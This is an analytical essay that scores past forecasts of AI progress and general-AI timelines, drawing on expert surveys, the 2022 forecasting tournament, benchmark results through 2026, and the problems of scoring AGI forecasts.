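Evaluators look at forecasts of intermediate milestones. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, researchers also estimated when AI would be able to do 32 narrower tasks, such as transcribing speech, writing good Python code and folding laundry. Levermore (2023) checked these forecasts six and a half years later and judged that AI had achieved ten of the tasks, while the researchers' answers had implied about nine. Their Brier score, for which lower is better, was 0.21. It would have been 0.27 if they had expected every task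 to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every task to take two-thirds as long.

So the researchers had the average pace about right up to early 2023, but it is less clear whether they knew which tasks would come first. Somebody who gave all 32 tasks the same 28% chance (nine in 32) would have scored 0.22. When Levermore randomly shuffled the dates among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31, but this was only one shuffle, and the average shuffle would score about 0.27. Levermore also rounded most of the researchers' probabilities down, which probably made their score look worse than it should.

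### Always twenty years away?

The older record consists mostly of one-off statements in books, articles and talks. The Singularity Institute had two researchers collect 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed those 95 in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint if the predictor gave a range.

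Armstrong and Sotala expected the predictions to be poor, because people learn to judge well through frequent practice and quick feedback, and AI forecasters get neither. The predicted dates often differed by fifty years. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala attributed to experts, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 (39%) attributed to non-experts. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and these followed a similar pattern. They concluded that expertise did not improve the predictions. They also found no support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying, since only 12 of 55 dates fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

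The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake caused by a misread spreadsheet, as Grace (2016) explained in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. Armstrong and Sotala both agreed. The column they had used recorded how somebody reached a prediction, for example by relying on expert authority, and not whether that person was an expert. As a result, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the mathematician I. J. Good each appeared in both groups. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which the research organisation RAND published in 2026, still quotes the original finding.

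Armstrong later repeated the count for each of the four groups into which AI Impacts had sorted the predictors. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, 54% of the dates predicted by researchers working on general AI were 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everybody else. All the groups except the last still favoured that period.

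Past predictions are weaker evidence than they seem that forecasters always put general AI about twenty years away. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version of the data that has only 65 predictions, after removing duplicates and entries that weren't about general AI. Most were made within twenty years of one another, which is too short a time to show whether the expected date keeps receding. If anything, the earliest forecasters were more optimistic than later ones. The overall median was 30 years, and all six predictions made before 1980 were shorter, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time.

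Armstrong's method may also have created part of the cluster. If a forecaster says "within forty years" and the analyst uses the midpoint of that range, the forecast is recorded as twenty years away, even if the forecaster meant forty.

People who choose to work on AI tend to be optimistic about it, which could bias forecasts towards early dates even if nobody picks a convenient one. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* notes that these researchers make most of the recorded predictions, and estimates that this biases the dates early by decades. People who volunteer predictions also tend to give earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys, by less than a decade according to a rough estimate from AI Impacts (2015).

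But optimists may also have had relevant knowledge. In statements made since 2000, the median predicted date was 2033 among researchers working on general AI and 2051 among other AI researchers. In 2015 it was reasonable to suspect that the earlier date came from enthusiasm. After the progress of 2025 and 2026, it is no longer clear which group was further off.

Credentials have been a poor guide to which forecasts are accurate. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where the founders of the field made plans that were far too optimistic. Their estimate would have seemed the most reliable one available at the time. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider who attacked the field in the 1960s, was much closer to the truth.

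### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was a more careful attempt to collect forecasts that could be scored later. Eighty superforecasters and 89 experts discussed their estimates in teams over four months in 2022, with prizes for good explanations. They stopped updating them on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports a median probability of general AI by 2030 of 1% among superforecasters, 3% among all experts and 9% among AI experts. For 2050, the medians were 20.5%, 45.5% and 46%. At most 32 superforecasters, 15 experts of all kinds and five AI experts gave these forecasts. The organisers' test for general AI was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that it existed, so participants had to forecast his judgement as well as the technology.

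Some of the long-term answers are inconsistent. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, but only a 3% chance that it would do so before 2100, even though the second period includes the first.

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI actually achieved.

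| AI result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were off by much more. The four results favour the experts' probabilities, but they aren't independent, because faster progress in language models would improve all four. The evidence for the experts' probabilities is therefore much weaker than the ratio of about 65 to 1 that independent results would give.

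The tournament's results on green technology are another reason for caution. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it actually cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, experts by more. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and green technology, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. They may simply be hopeful about the technologies they work on.

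Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. The median forecast was much more accurate, but was still no better than extending the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no significant link between people's short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. The superforecasters' poor results on AI are a reason to doubt their 1% estimate, but don't show what the right number was.

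### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Respondents to AI Digest's survey were very different from the superforecasters. Most were early in their careers, and half expected HLMI by 2030. Their median forecasts for 2025 were nearly exact for machine-learning research and mathematics, too high for software engineering, and too low for cybersecurity and computer use, but their largest error was in a financial forecast.

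Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares the widest range of groups. Todd finds that superforecasters and the public most underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months, that AI experts also underestimated it, and that mostly only company leaders overestimated it. The table combines examples from both reviews with one from the LEAP panel's spring 2026 survey.

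| Forecasters | What they forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI Digest respondents | 62% on Cybench at the end of 2025 | 82% |
| AI Digest respondents | 88% on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025 | 80.9% |
| AI Digest respondents | $16 billion annualised revenue for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 | $30.4 billion |
| LEAP experts | AI completes 3.4-hour programming tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
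| Superforecasters | $90 billion annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
| Todd | 97% on FrontierMath in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054 | September 2026 |

The forecast about task length went out of date the fastest. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the record stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. A new measurement more than doubled that record before the survey closed on 11 May.

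The researchers' mistake about mathematics was much larger. In AI Impacts' latest survey, in December 2024, their median estimate for a result comparable to solving one of the Millennium Prize problems was about thirty years. OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of those problems 21 months later. Todd had given such a result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Armstrong and Sotala had warned in 2012 that progress that depends on new insights is much harder to date than progress that comes from steady work and money. They were right about the difficulty, but unpredictable insights can come earlier than expected, as these did.

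Todd gives two reasons why the forecasts underestimated progress. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. Todd also expected scores to rise by similar amounts each year. On many benchmarks, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a low score can start to climb very quickly.

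Company leaders' forecasts were too fast by a factor of between one and three, so events they predicted in six months generally took six to 18. The *AI 2027* scenario was more accurate. Events have moved at 70–90% of its pace, so a year of the scenario has taken 13 to 17 months. But it underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn. It predicted $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

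In early 2025, the leaders predicted general AI in two to five years. If their error grew in proportion to the length of the forecast, that would mean a date between 2027 and 2040, but nobody knows whether it grows that way. Todd's comparison is also informal, covers only 18 months, and largely defends his own earlier article. But the clearest misses are based on published numbers, and most are in the same direction.

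### From benchmarks to general AI

Survey dates for general AI aren't necessarily too late by the same amount as the dates for mathematics. HLMI arrives only when machines can do every task, so its date depends on the task that takes machines longest to master. Researchers surveyed in 2016 gave even odds that a machine would fold laundry as well as a person by early 2022, but Levermore found that machines still couldn't a year later. By then, AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected in writing text and code, and slower in robotics and playing games.

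An AI could be general without being able to fold laundry, but the same problem applies to cognitive work. Forecasters know most about tasks that a computer can mark, because those are the tasks with published scores. So far, they have also been right that AI would have little visible effect on total employment and economic output. These results could mean that general AI will arrive soon but companies will take time to adopt it, or that benchmarks leave out the hardest parts of people's jobs.

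In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI after 2030 predicted scores on the research-related benchmarks slightly more accurately than people who expected it by 2030, but chance could easily explain the difference. Some people in the two groups may have agreed about the next year's scores and disagreed only about how much those scores mean.

Taken together, the recent record justifies moving most surveys' dates for general AI earlier. It doesn't provide a number of years to subtract.

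### Four criticisms of AGI forecasting

RAND's review argues that nobody can evaluate forecasters' records on AGI, because AGI hasn't arrived, and that people who do well on short, precise questions may do badly on long, vague ones. The tournament and AI Impacts' surveys both support the second point. In the surveys, researchers judged the pace of narrow tasks well in 2016, but their 2024 forecasts for mathematics were off by decades. But short-term results can still refute the reasoning behind a long-term date. Anyone who expected general AI late because AI was bad at original mathematics has lost that reason, even if general AI does arrive late. Another batch of the tournament's questions, including the one about Bostrom, will provide more evidence when it resolves in 2030.

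Another criticism is that "AGI" is too unclear to forecast. AI may be expert at programming and still fail at simple physical reasoning, so there may be no single scale on which it approaches human ability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* answers that defining AGI as performing all tasks as well as human experts makes sense even if progress is uneven. It is still hard to judge how close a system has come, since one that beats people in 80% of fields could be close to AGI or stuck on the last 20%. Organisers can reduce disputes by naming a judge or a test in advance, though relying on a single judge like Bostrom adds uncertainty about how he will decide.

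People and companies with a stake in the results also produce some of the forecasts and much of the evidence. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. Meta entered a specially tuned version of one of its models in a public ranking. Independent testing helps to correct for such interests. OpenAI reported a score of about 25% for o3 on FrontierMath, while the best that Epoch AI measured was closer to 19%. But a stake in the result doesn't make a forecast wrong. Over the past 18 months, company leaders, who had the strongest reasons to exaggerate, were more accurate than most people who had no such reasons.

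The last difficulty is that forecasts can change what they predict. Moore's law began as an observation about chips and became a target for the industry because firms believed they would fall behind if they missed it. Similarly, a forecast that general AI will arrive early may attract money that speeds its arrival, or frighten governments into delaying it. Turchin's reviewers were concerned about the first effect when they advised him to remove his dates.

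Forecasters can deal with this by giving a separate probability for each possible response. Suppose a forecaster gives general AI a 50% chance by 2032 if governments don't intervene and 15% if they ban it. If governments do ban it, the evaluator scores only the 15%, so a forecast that helped to bring about the ban doesn't count as a failure. The AI Futures Project's November dates are partly conditional in this way, since they assume no deliberate slowdown. The drawback is that the evaluator can't check the 50% after a ban.

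RAND's review rates growth in computing power and investment as the most robust signals, and specific dates as among the least robust. This is consistent with the tournament's results, in which people's forecasts were no more accurate than extending a simple trend. But extending a trend works only while its rate stays the same, and many of the forecasts for 2026 were wrong because progress had sped up.

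### Is there a record for developers?

Nobody can score a forecast of who will build general AI first until it exists. Scoring would then be easy. The evaluator would add up (p − o)² over all the possible builders, where p is the probability the forecast gave each one, and o is 1 for the one that built it first and 0 for the others. A perfect forecast would score 0, and complete confidence in a wrong answer would score 2.

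A hypothetical respondent in 2011 who gave 25% each to industry, academia and the military, 10% each to small groups and open-source projects, and 5% to anything else would get a Brier score of 0.71 (lower is better) whether a company or a government builds general AI first. The later Metaculus forecasters, who gave companies about 72% and governments 14%, would score about 0.10 if a company is first and 1.26 if a government is.

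The only evidence so far about who will build general AI is who builds the leading systems today. The 2011 respondents favoured large organisations over small groups and open-source projects, and large companies do lead. But the respondents rated academia and the military about as highly as industry, and neither builds the leading models. Someone who divided their attention according to those ratings would have given about two-thirds of it to academia and the military.

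Yudkowsky's 2009 ranking, which put start-ups first, has held up at least as well. OpenAI and Anthropic didn't exist when he gave it, and both began small. A forecaster who said "a small group" could claim Anthropic as a success by looking at 2021, and one who said "a large company" could do so by looking at 2026. A usable record therefore needs a fixed date as well as fixed categories. For instance, forecasters could be asked which type of developer will own the best model on a named benchmark at the end of 2028. That question would have an answer within about two years, and repeating it every year would test whether forecasters notice when the lead passes from one type to another.
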